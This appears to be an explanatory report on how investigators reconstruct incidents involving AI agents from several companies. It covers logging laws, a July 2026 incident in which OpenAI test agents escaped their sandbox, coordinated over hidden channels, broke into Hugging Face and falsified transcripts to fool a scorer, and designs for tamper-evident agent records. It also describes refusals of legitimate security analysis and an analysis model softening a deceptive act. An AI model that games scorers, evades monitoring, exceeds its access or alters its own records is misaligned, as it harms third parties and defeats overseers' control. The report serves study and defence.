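Separate EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of these models must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to keep these records for at least five years.

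### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws mainly cover companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than companies that use agents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

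Most incidents between companies' agents, such as a wrongful payment of $480,000, would not qualify under California's definition. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have annual independent audits.

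| Law | Who must keep or report what | Period | Who can demand or receive it | Does it cover another company's records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems keep automatic logs | At least six months | National authorities | No, only logs under the company's control |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical incidents and keep the originals of documents they publish with redactions | Report within 15 days; keep originals for five years | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general enforces the law | No |
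| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Report within 72 hours; no period for customers' agent logs | The state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers undergo independent audits | Every year from 2028; no period for customers' agent logs | The independent auditor | No |

None of these laws would normally require the retailer, the supplier or the bank to keep its agent's log of the disputed order. Buying goods and requesting payment aren't high-risk uses under the EU Act, and the state laws don't cover companies merely because they use a powerful model.

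Courts can require companies to keep and hand over more records. In US federal cases, companies must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once they expect a lawsuit. The parties can demand records from one another and subpoena companies outside the case, such as a model vendor. If a company deliberately destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, the court can presume that the records were unfavorable to that company. But no court can recover a log that the supplier never created, or one that it routinely deleted before anyone complained.

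Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff between agents. The record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A standard way to identify agents would connect each record to a responsible company. Srinivasan notes that a California law, AB 316, already stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm. The law doesn't determine which of several companies was at fault, so Srinivasan also proposes rules for dividing liability among them.

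### When nobody runs the whole system

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes from 13 countries worked in Singapore toward a consensus on AI safety. The resulting guidance says authorized people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. Under this guidance, developers should build systems that log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans, and companies that deploy agents should protect the logs against tampering. When several agents work together, the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that assigns tasks to agents and collects their results) is responsible for keeping their records coherent across company boundaries.

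This division of work makes sense if one company coordinates the others. For example, a travel agency's software might assign flight and hotel bookings to agents from two outside companies. The agency could give both bookings the same number and require both companies to return their logs in one format. It still couldn't inspect their systems unless the contracts allowed it, and it might have reasons to blame them.

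Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations share a platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The first has an obvious operator for the orchestration layer, and the second may have one if the platform's rules assign the job. The third has none, so the Singapore guidance doesn't identify anyone to keep the records coherent.

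The dispute resembles the third arrangement, because nobody directs all three agents. The supplier could coordinate because it deals with both other companies, but it also has the most to gain from losing the cancellation. Without a regulator like the one behind the Consolidated Audit Trail, the three companies would have to agree on a neutral record keeper in advance, by contract.

### Privacy and trade secrets

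Wider logging would expose more people's information. An agent's input may contain customers' names, addresses and private messages, as well as documents unrelated to the incident. Keeping all of it may conflict with EU data protection law, which requires companies to limit the personal data they collect and how long they keep it.

A copyright case against OpenAI shows how far preserving evidence can intrude on privacy. In May 2025, a US judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. It decided that removing identifying details and limiting who could see the conversations protected privacy enough.

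Companies can reduce the exposure by storing inputs without disclosing all of them. They could encrypt the inputs, delete them after a fixed period if nobody reports a problem, and keep only the relevant ones if someone does. An investigator could then see the messages about one order without reading the rest. Companies would need to choose a long enough period, because some harm takes months to notice.

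Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The retailer's instructions to its agent might include the highest price the retailer will pay, which the supplier could use in their next negotiation. A court can limit access to such material to lawyers and independent experts. The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets they receive, and California lets developers redact them from published documents.

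Confidentiality can also prevent a company from recording the evidence. Some model vendors show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying the model. The supplier could then log everything it received and still lack the full reasoning behind its agent's payment request. The vendor might have that reasoning, but only until it deletes its logs.

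## Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Several groups of investigators have since tried to reconstruct what the agents did, using records from both companies and from outside services. They had much more evidence than the three companies in the dispute would probably have, including the agents' written reasoning. Even so, their accounts disagree about when some events happened, some records are missing, and agents had falsified others.

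### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. On July 7, OpenAI began launching at least tens of thousands of agents, which should have had no contact with one another and no access to the internet. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. Many of the agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

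Some agents discovered that they could use Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software, to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

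About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for information about the test. They first took over a sandbox, an environment for running untrusted code, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. From there they attacked Hugging Face's servers, and between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on those servers and copied private code and data. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

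All the agents belonged to OpenAI, but the evidence was spread across several organizations. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the message board, Hugging Face had its servers' logs, and more evidence was on the Modal sandbox, at a storage service and on public websites. The incident is therefore a test of how well investigators can combine records from several companies, but not of what happens when each company has its own agent to defend.

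### Two investigations of the same event

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company didn't yet know which model the agents used. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates this contact to July 17, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to July 16, in a timeline based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

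On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. They had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

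OpenAI writes only that the matching credentials made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident. Two attackers can steal the same credential, especially if the first one leaves it somewhere public, as these agents often did. Together, a shared credential, a shared storage account and the name of OpenAI's server are much harder to explain as a coincidence.

The companies linked their records by identifiers, as the Consolidated Audit Trail does with routing numbers, and none of the matches depended on timestamps. Nobody had created these identifiers for that purpose, and the companies found the link partly by luck. For four days after the announcement, each company had part of the evidence without knowing it. If OpenAI had deleted its copies of the credentials without telling Hugging Face, the companies might have taken longer to find the connection.

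### Logs from the attackers' base

Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13.

Most of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own machines. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox. They then matched the commands in those logs with records from Hugging Face's servers. The servers' records showed only what had arrived, while the sandbox's logs showed what the agents had sent, so each could partly confirm the other.

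The total is a minimum, because it includes only the actions that investigators could recover. The sandbox's logs were incomplete, and Hugging Face couldn't see what the agents did inside OpenAI. The agents had also encrypted much of the data they moved. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only 25 percent of the stolen secrets. The rest were in the logs but encrypted, and investigators found them after working out the agents' encryption key.

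### One attacker or hundreds

Hugging Face's summary calls the attacker "the agent", as if a single agent had carried out the whole campaign. This is understandable because the company saw commands coming from one sandbox. OpenAI's report, published a month later, describes many agents working on separate test tasks. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for the others. An agent later got a Hugging Face server to disclose private information, and agents in other test runs repeated the technique.

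Treating 700 agents as one participant makes every action look as if it could have influenced all the later ones. Treating one agent's separate conversations as one participant causes the same problem. Readers can then infer connections that never existed, even if the timeline gives the right time for every action.

The accounts also differ on the agents' goal. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many were already confident that their task had no solution to steal. Hugging Face probably could not have learned this from its logs alone.

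Some of the times in Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts differ by hours. noze reports that in Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands with full control of the Modal sandbox from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI lists the first code run there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. Clock error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. "First confirmed" means only that the agents had full control by that time. OpenAI's later times may mark the earliest evidence it found, whereas Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself.

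Agreement between the accounts is not always independent confirmation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account. OpenAI says work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the attack.

### Putting times on the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. They eventually worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Each transcript had approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available.

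They looked instead for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or receiving a web page that included the current time. They assumed that the steps between two such moments all took equally long.

Suppose an agent saw 14:00:00 at step 100 and 14:10:00 at step 120. The 20 steps took ten minutes, an average of 30 seconds each, so the method would place step 110 at 14:05:00. But if the agent waited eight minutes for one command just after step 102, and the other steps were equally quick, step 110 happened at about 14:08:57, and the estimate would be almost four minutes early. If both clock readings are right, the investigator can still know that step 110 happened between 14:00 and 14:10.

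To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid one known time, estimated it from the others and compared the two. They did this for about 139,000 known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90 percent of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes.

These figures probably overstate how accurate the estimates are across the transcripts as a whole. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the times hidden for the test had other known times close by. The test gave little evidence about accuracy in long stretches without a clock reading or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and Wijk and colleagues warn that other estimates in such places may also be off by hours.

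They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten whose times were estimated. This was a useful check because OpenAI's times didn't come from the transcripts, but 20 actions are too few to reveal rare large errors.

The main steps of the attack offer another comparison. All times are in UTC.

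| Event | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start the main message board | July 8, 16:01 | July 8, about 23:00 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41 | July 10, about 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server discloses private information | July 11, 04:38 | July 11, about 04:40 |
| An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | July 11, about 16:00 |

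The last three pairs agree closely, but the accounts differ on other details. For instance, OpenAI counts 14 working credentials in the first find, while Wijk and colleagues count two.

The two times in the first row may differ by seven hours because they refer to different events. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent that started the board learned to create entries seven hours before it concluded that its task was impossible and asked other agents for help. If it asked at about 23:00, it created its first test entries at about 16:00, almost exactly OpenAI's time, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as the first message. The investigators need to agree on what counts as the event before they compare times, as with Lamport's question about when a computer "receives" a message.

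### Who acted first?

Errors of a few minutes don't affect the main sequence, because the discovery of the credentials, the disclosure of private information and the first command on a server were many hours apart. They matter when several agents had the same idea at about the same time. If each estimate can be off by up to five minutes, the times reliably order only actions more than ten minutes apart. A ten-minute gap isn't enough in the stretches where estimates may be off by hours.

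On July 9, one agent announced a technique for falsifying the record of its own actions, and many others adopted it. At least three agents seem to have falsified their records earlier. Wijk and colleagues suggest that these agents publicized their methods less effectively, but add that the timestamps may be wrong. A search also found a falsified record that seemed to predate the message board. The researchers now think that its timestamp was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the record wasn't falsified.

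Investigators can often work out the order of events from messages when the estimated times are too inaccurate. On July 11, one agent praised another's method of getting information from Hugging Face, reproduced it and posted its results. The reproduction must have come after the original discovery, even if the estimated times are wrong. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on this kind of evidence, tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they can say more about which agents learned from which than about which agent was first.

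This way of estimating times would not help settle the dispute between the retailer, the supplier and the bank. The retailer canceled two seconds before the supplier requested payment, and the method's median error is six times that gap. An investigator would do better to compare when messages were sent and received, which narrowed the time of the payment request to a range of 0.4 seconds.

### Tracing 100 messages

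Wijk and colleagues also checked how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Any message without a matching action meant that the transcripts were missing some activity.

On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first sample, 15 messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. OpenAI then took a larger sample, narrowed it to about 300 messages clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of them to their writers. Since the search missed some matches, the true share was probably a little higher. Wijk and colleagues put OpenAI's result at roughly 30 percent.

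The selection left out most of the agents' activity related to the attack. It had looked reasonable, because an investigator would naturally start with transcripts that mention the attack. Investigators could not detect the omission from those transcripts alone and needed a second record, the message board, to find it.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board, including some the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them. They linked six more to an agent in the collection but couldn't find the action, and they found no writer for the last one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, but with one message in a sample of 100 unmatched, the true figure could be as low as about 95 percent.

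The larger collection also changed their findings. They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the records.

A random sample can show that much of a record is missing, but it will probably miss a single deliberate omission. Suppose the supplier exchanged 10,000 messages with its customers and removed only the retailer's cancellation from its log. An investigator who compared the two sides' logs for 100 of those messages, chosen at random, would have a 1 percent chance of including the cancellation. In a dispute over one order, the investigator should check every message about that order and use sampling to judge the rest of the log.

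Because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board, the test could show that the transcripts covered the copy well, but not that the copy was complete. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that it hadn't.

### The remaining gaps

Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity. Sometimes an agent's software environment returned to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent transcript and its memory of that period, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent later saw two messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets erased 3 to 4 percent of the activity after agents found the board. Other transcripts end too early. Overall, the researchers think they had a little over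 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

If the agents had kept signed logs, a reset could also have made an honest agent look as if it had equivocated. The same can happen to a company that restores a log from an old backup.

It's also unclear how the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but didn't examine the ends of those transcripts to confirm it. The end of a transcript doesn't by itself show whether the agent stopped or only the recording did.

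The agents also had hidden channels, including messages left elsewhere in Artifactory and a different message board that was active about five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimates that the copy of the main board includes at least 95 percent of the unauthorized communication through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues consider this plausible but didn't check it carefully. Agents also shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, but transcript searches suggest that these routes carried only a small part of the relevant communication.

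Because of these channels, investigators should be cautious about calling two discoveries independent. One agent believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same moment, although its own first message had helped to start the main board. Shared training can also make agents act alike without any contact. OpenAI says some of the agents used a model that had trained while an earlier message board existed. That may have made them more likely to look for a new one, but a log of the July messages wouldn't show this.

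### Falsified records and possible deletions

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the collection, contain false records of the agent's tool use. Wijk and colleagues think the true share is somewhat higher because their search missed some cases. The agents wrongly expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the false records were meant to fool the scorer rather than human investigators.

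All the successful falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, even though they looked for subtler cases. They argue that if agents had learned to falsify records without leaving signs, some intermediate cases would probably have turned up. This is reasonable, but successful concealment is by definition hard to find.

Wijk and colleagues also found many attempts by agents to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, but no successes. Agents tried to change or delete messages on the board too, but none of these attempts seemed to work. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy of the board that investigators received, but can't rule it out. OpenAI says that agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory on July 13 and again on July 19. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so the agents had opportunities to change it before then. The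 investigators had no transcripts from the later break-in.

Copies held outside OpenAI can help here, because neither its staff nor its agents could change them afterwards. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes two public repositories where agents had stored stolen files, tools and results. HiddenLayer listed 547 objects during the incident and retrieved 510 of them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by researchers from several organizations, reconstructs the intrusion from public evidence, including the agents' attempts to remove traces of their work. Such copies can help show that a record is false, but they cover only what the agents left in public.

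### AI models as investigators

Neither Hugging Face nor the METR and Redwood team could have read all this material by hand in the time they had. Hugging Face used AI agents to build a timeline from its log, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days. SANS, a security training organization, describes logs full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software, which would also have slowed human readers.

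The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help. An investigator has to show the model real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish the investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and used it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

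Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol until the company turned off the filters that were blocking their work. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to the model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, and they could check only part of it.

The investigators did catch some of the model's errors. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model replied that the first might have made the behavior sound too serious.

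GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and about 5 percent of the agents used it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have detected any. Their counts of agents, messages and falsified records depend partly on its work.

The figures that they could check against other evidence deserve more trust. They could compare time estimates with known times and traced messages with actions in the transcripts, but they couldn't check summaries of what an agent was thinking in this way. A model that had no part in the attack could have repeated some of the analysis. If OpenAI had run that model on its own machines, the transcripts could have stayed within the company.

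### OpenAI's terms

METR and Redwood had no power to demand OpenAI's records, so they had to negotiate for evidence. A prosecutor could have used a court to obtain it. Schneier asks why the US authorities haven't charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and the test's role. OpenAI set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the first unauthorized message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

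The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data and question its researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI switched to a new copy of Artifactory with an empty message board. OpenAI assured them that they weren't missing any critical steps between June 26 and July 6, but they couldn't check this.

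OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to rely on that statement, but it comes from people who had seen the material and OpenAI's edits.

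A critic could object that, under these terms, the company under investigation chose the period, supplied the evidence and edited the result. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. They say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions despite these tradeoffs.

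Their account of the negotiations partly supports both sides. On August 3 they proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI initially preferred to publish sooner and describe the gaps clearly. After the tests showed how little the first selection covered, OpenAI invited them back and supplied most of what they wanted. This gave them much better evidence, though OpenAI could have refused to provide it.

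METR wants such investigations to become normal practice. In a July post, it had described what outsiders should examine after an incident like this one, including three questions that the agreement with OpenAI didn't cover: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how their behavior had arisen in training. Wijk and colleagues argue that companies should bring in independent researchers early, and call OpenAI's cooperation a strong precedent.

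## Proposals for agent records that no operator can rewrite alone

METR and Redwood saw OpenAI's records only because OpenAI agreed to show them. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give other parties evidence of an agent's actions before anything goes wrong, so that the operator couldn't rewrite it later without being noticed. They differ most in who signs the record: the agent's operator, a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, the service that receives the agent's request, or the companies on both sides. Some proposals are only designs. Researchers have tested others in simulations or small prototypes, but not in real disputes.

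### Records signed by the operator

The operator can see more of what its agent does than anyone else can. It can record what the agent proposed, which rules the operator's software checked, whether a person approved, and what happened next. It can also start recording without asking other companies to change anything.

The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* saves all this for each action, along with the documents the agent relied on, the software version and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because vendors may forbid customers to log it. The system links the entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches of, for example, 100. It publishes a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, and each fingerprint also depends on the previous one. If the operator changes a published batch, it no longer matches the fingerprint on the blockchain.

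The researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They also created second versions of the log that branched off at ten points. A hash chain alone detected every reordering but missed an edit or deletion of the last entry. Adding a Merkle tree for each batch detected those too. Only the blockchain detected the second versions, because each was consistent on its own. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272.

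An operator can still rewrite a batch before publishing it. At one event per second, a batch of 100 takes more than a minute and a half to fill. The supplier's part of the dispute took less than five seconds, so it could fall entirely within one unpublished batch. Publishing more often shortens this window but costs more. With batches of 100, the researchers estimate that publishing 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Publishing every event separately on the cheaper network would cost about $230, or a fraction of a cent per event, which a company could easily afford for every large payment.

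NovaFabric, the system by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, uses a time-stamping service and a witnessed log instead of a blockchain. A separate program signs the records, so the agent doesn't need the key. If that program is unreachable and local storage fills up, NovaFabric drops events so that the agent can keep working, but this also lets a dishonest operator blame a fault for a gap in the records. K-Veritas instead blocks an action until the record has an entry for it.

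In a test with 314 machines, NovaFabric's intake service lost no records but could accept only about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1 percent of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also states that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record without any later check detecting it. The same is true of any record that only the operator signs.

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each agent sign its own actions and add them to a Merkle log. Before acting on a request, the next agent asks a proof server for proof that the earlier steps are in the log, and refuses if a proof or signature is missing. The record can therefore prevent harm as well as help explain it. In the dispute, the bank's agent could have confirmed that the supplier's agent had logged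 the order. It wouldn't have learned about the cancellation if the supplier's agent had left it out, because the check covers only the steps that the supplier's agent presents.

### Records signed at a gateway

If every tool call has to pass through a gateway, which is separate software with its own signing key, an agent that misbehaves can't skip or edit entries. A gateway also works with outside services that haven't adopted the scheme. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes several such products, including Pipelock, which runs beside the agent. The agent's operator normally runs the gateway too, so these products protect the operator from its agent better than they protect other companies from the operator. Pipelock's developers plan a version in which an independent third party signs, but they hadn't released it when Figuera wrote in May 2026.

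*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) puts a gateway in front of the agent that receives a request. Each company issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. The gateway checks the caller's certificate and can also require a signed report of the caller's model, tools and instructions. It then checks each of the receiving agent's tool calls against fixed rules. The receiving company signs a hash-chained log, in which each entry names the requesting agent, the model that acted, the time and the tool. The log would give an investigator the model's name, which ordinary traces may omit. However, the report about the caller comes from the caller's own computer, so a dishonest company could falsify it.

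Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attacks in a simulation of two universities' offices. They tried most attacks 75 times, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions, and a panel of five judge models decided whether each attempt had failed. With no defenses, 43 percent of attacks failed, mostly because the models refused to cooperate. With the gateway, 84 percent failed. Those figures include three attacks for which Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the results; without them, the figures were 40 and 80 percent. The models completed normal tasks about as often with the gateway as without it, and its checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

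These figures measure how well the gateway blocks attacks, not whether an investigator could reconstruct one. A much smaller test of the log detected changed entries and forged signatures, but not entries deleted from the end. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that anyone with the company's key could also replace the whole log with a different one. They suggest adding outside witnesses, which would bring ATI closer to the other proposals.

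### HANSARD's five recorders

HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, goes further than a single gateway. It places recorders outside the agents' control at five points:

- when an agent calls its model
- when it uses a tool
- when it sends a message to another agent
- when it writes to its memory
- when it delegates a task

An agent can't do much without passing at least one recorder. The recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware, don't follow instructions in the material they record, and continuously publish fingerprints of their logs to a transparency log.

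Each recorder also numbers its entries separately for each channel. Suppose the supplier's recorder records the retailer's order as entry 1, the cancellation as entry 2 and a later question as entry 3. If entry 2 goes missing, monitoring software can detect the gap and raise an alarm as soon as entry 3 arrives. In the dispute, the cancellation was the retailer's last message, so deleting its entry would leave no gap. Only a published fingerprint that already covered the entry would reveal the deletion.

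Before the agents start work, the company signs and publishes a "readiness profile". This lists the channels it will record and the ones it knows it won't, how long it will keep the records, and what will trigger an alarm. A court could then distinguish evidence the company never promised to keep from evidence that has gone missing. If the supplier had promised to record every message from the retailer, it couldn't later say it didn't normally log cancellations.

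The numbers don't help if the supplier controls the recorder, because the recorder could ignore the cancellation and give number 2 to the next message. The supplier's log alone would not reveal the omission, but the retailer's recorder would show two messages sent while the supplier's showed only one received. HANSARD therefore relies on comparing records across organizations to expose a colluding recorder.

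A mismatch still doesn't show who is at fault, and no mismatch appears if the companies at both ends of a channel agree to leave a message out. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require independent recorders in different organizations to agree before a finding can name a responsible party.

Nobody has reported building HANSARD. Its designers say they don't know whether a busy system could support five recorders, and a company could easily overlook a channel when it writes the profile.

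### Receipts from the receiving service

The service that receives an agent's request is a better witness than the agent's operator in one respect. It saw the request, and the operator doesn't control its signing key. Figuera's protocol, Sello, uses this to protect an agent's owner, the person or company the agent acts for, when another company runs the agent. It works as follows:

1. The owner gets a signed authorization token for the agent. The token contains the owner's public encryption key and can list the logs to use.
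2. The agent calls a service and presents the token. The service checks the token's signature, so the agent can't substitute a different encryption key.
3. The service carries out the request or refuses it. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, fingerprints of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted version.
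5. The service sends the receipt to a public log with independent witnesses, and the log returns a proof of inclusion.
6. The owner searches the log for the token's fingerprint, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the receipts.

If the operator later shows the owner an altered history, it won't match the receipts, which the operator can't forge without a service's key.

Keys still get stolen, so Sello has a rule for which receipts to accept afterwards. Owners go by the time the log added a receipt, not the date written in it. Suppose a thief copies a service's key at noon and the service revokes it at 3 p.m. At 4 p.m. the thief signs a false receipt and dates it 11 a.m. That date would make the receipt look valid, but the owner rejects it because the log added it after 3 p.m. The thief can't move the log's time back to before the revocation.

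This rule still accepts false receipts that reached the log between noon and 3 p.m. It also rejects genuine receipts that arrive after 3 p.m., even if the work was done before then, and it relies on the log's clock.

Figuera measured Sello on a laptop, using a stand-in for the log that ran inside the test program, so the results don't include the time to reach a real log over the internet. A service needed about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and record it in the stand-in, and an owner needed about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt took up 467 bytes. At the rate measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Figuera suggests that services send receipts in the background so that agents don't have to wait, but a service could then answer the agent and never send the receipt.

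Sello also has limits that faster software wouldn't remove. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, and the owner can't distinguish this from an agent that did nothing. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. The log's operator can return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten will pass every check. To guard against such omissions, owners could download the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several logs.

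The protocol fits the dispute poorly. The receipt for the cancellation would have to come from the supplier, which has no reason to sign it. The bank would sign a receipt for the payment request but encrypt it for the supplier, whose agent made the request, so the retailer couldn't read it. Figuera suggests an extension that would also encrypt receipts for a regulator, and the same method could include the retailer if the companies agreed on it beforehand.

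### Evidence signed by both sides

If both companies sign a message, the sender can't deny sending it, the receiver can't deny accepting it, and neither can produce a false version alone. In Signet, one of the tools Figuera reviews, the tool server signs its responses with its own key. Figuera's comparison table nevertheless marks Signet as lacking receiver-side signatures, which makes Sello look more distinctive than it is.

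Alshammari and Bahsi propose that companies keep a bundle of evidence for each message, which an outsider can check years later without contacting any of the companies' systems. The bundle always contains the sender's signature and a proof that the message is in a log. The companies' agreed policy can also require a witness's countersignature, proof that entries were only ever added to the log, proof of the sender's authority, and a receipt signed by the receiver. The receipt shows that the receiver accepted the message for processing under a particular policy, but not that anyone understood the message or acted on it correctly.

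A test of a prototype used 300 invented medical cases, each with a referral, an order for a scan, a result and an insurance claim, which made 1,200 bundles. The software also checked 17 bundles with damaged or missing evidence and rejected all of them.

Further tests found a serious flaw. Each insurance claim named the scan result it relied on. When the researchers substituted another valid result from the same examination, the software accepted it in all 50 trials. Every signature was genuine, but the software hadn't checked that it had the right result. In the corrected version, the claim's signed reference includes the fingerprint of a specific message and its place in the log. This version rejected all 200 wrong references. In a separate test of signed receipts, 2,000 checks all gave the expected answer.

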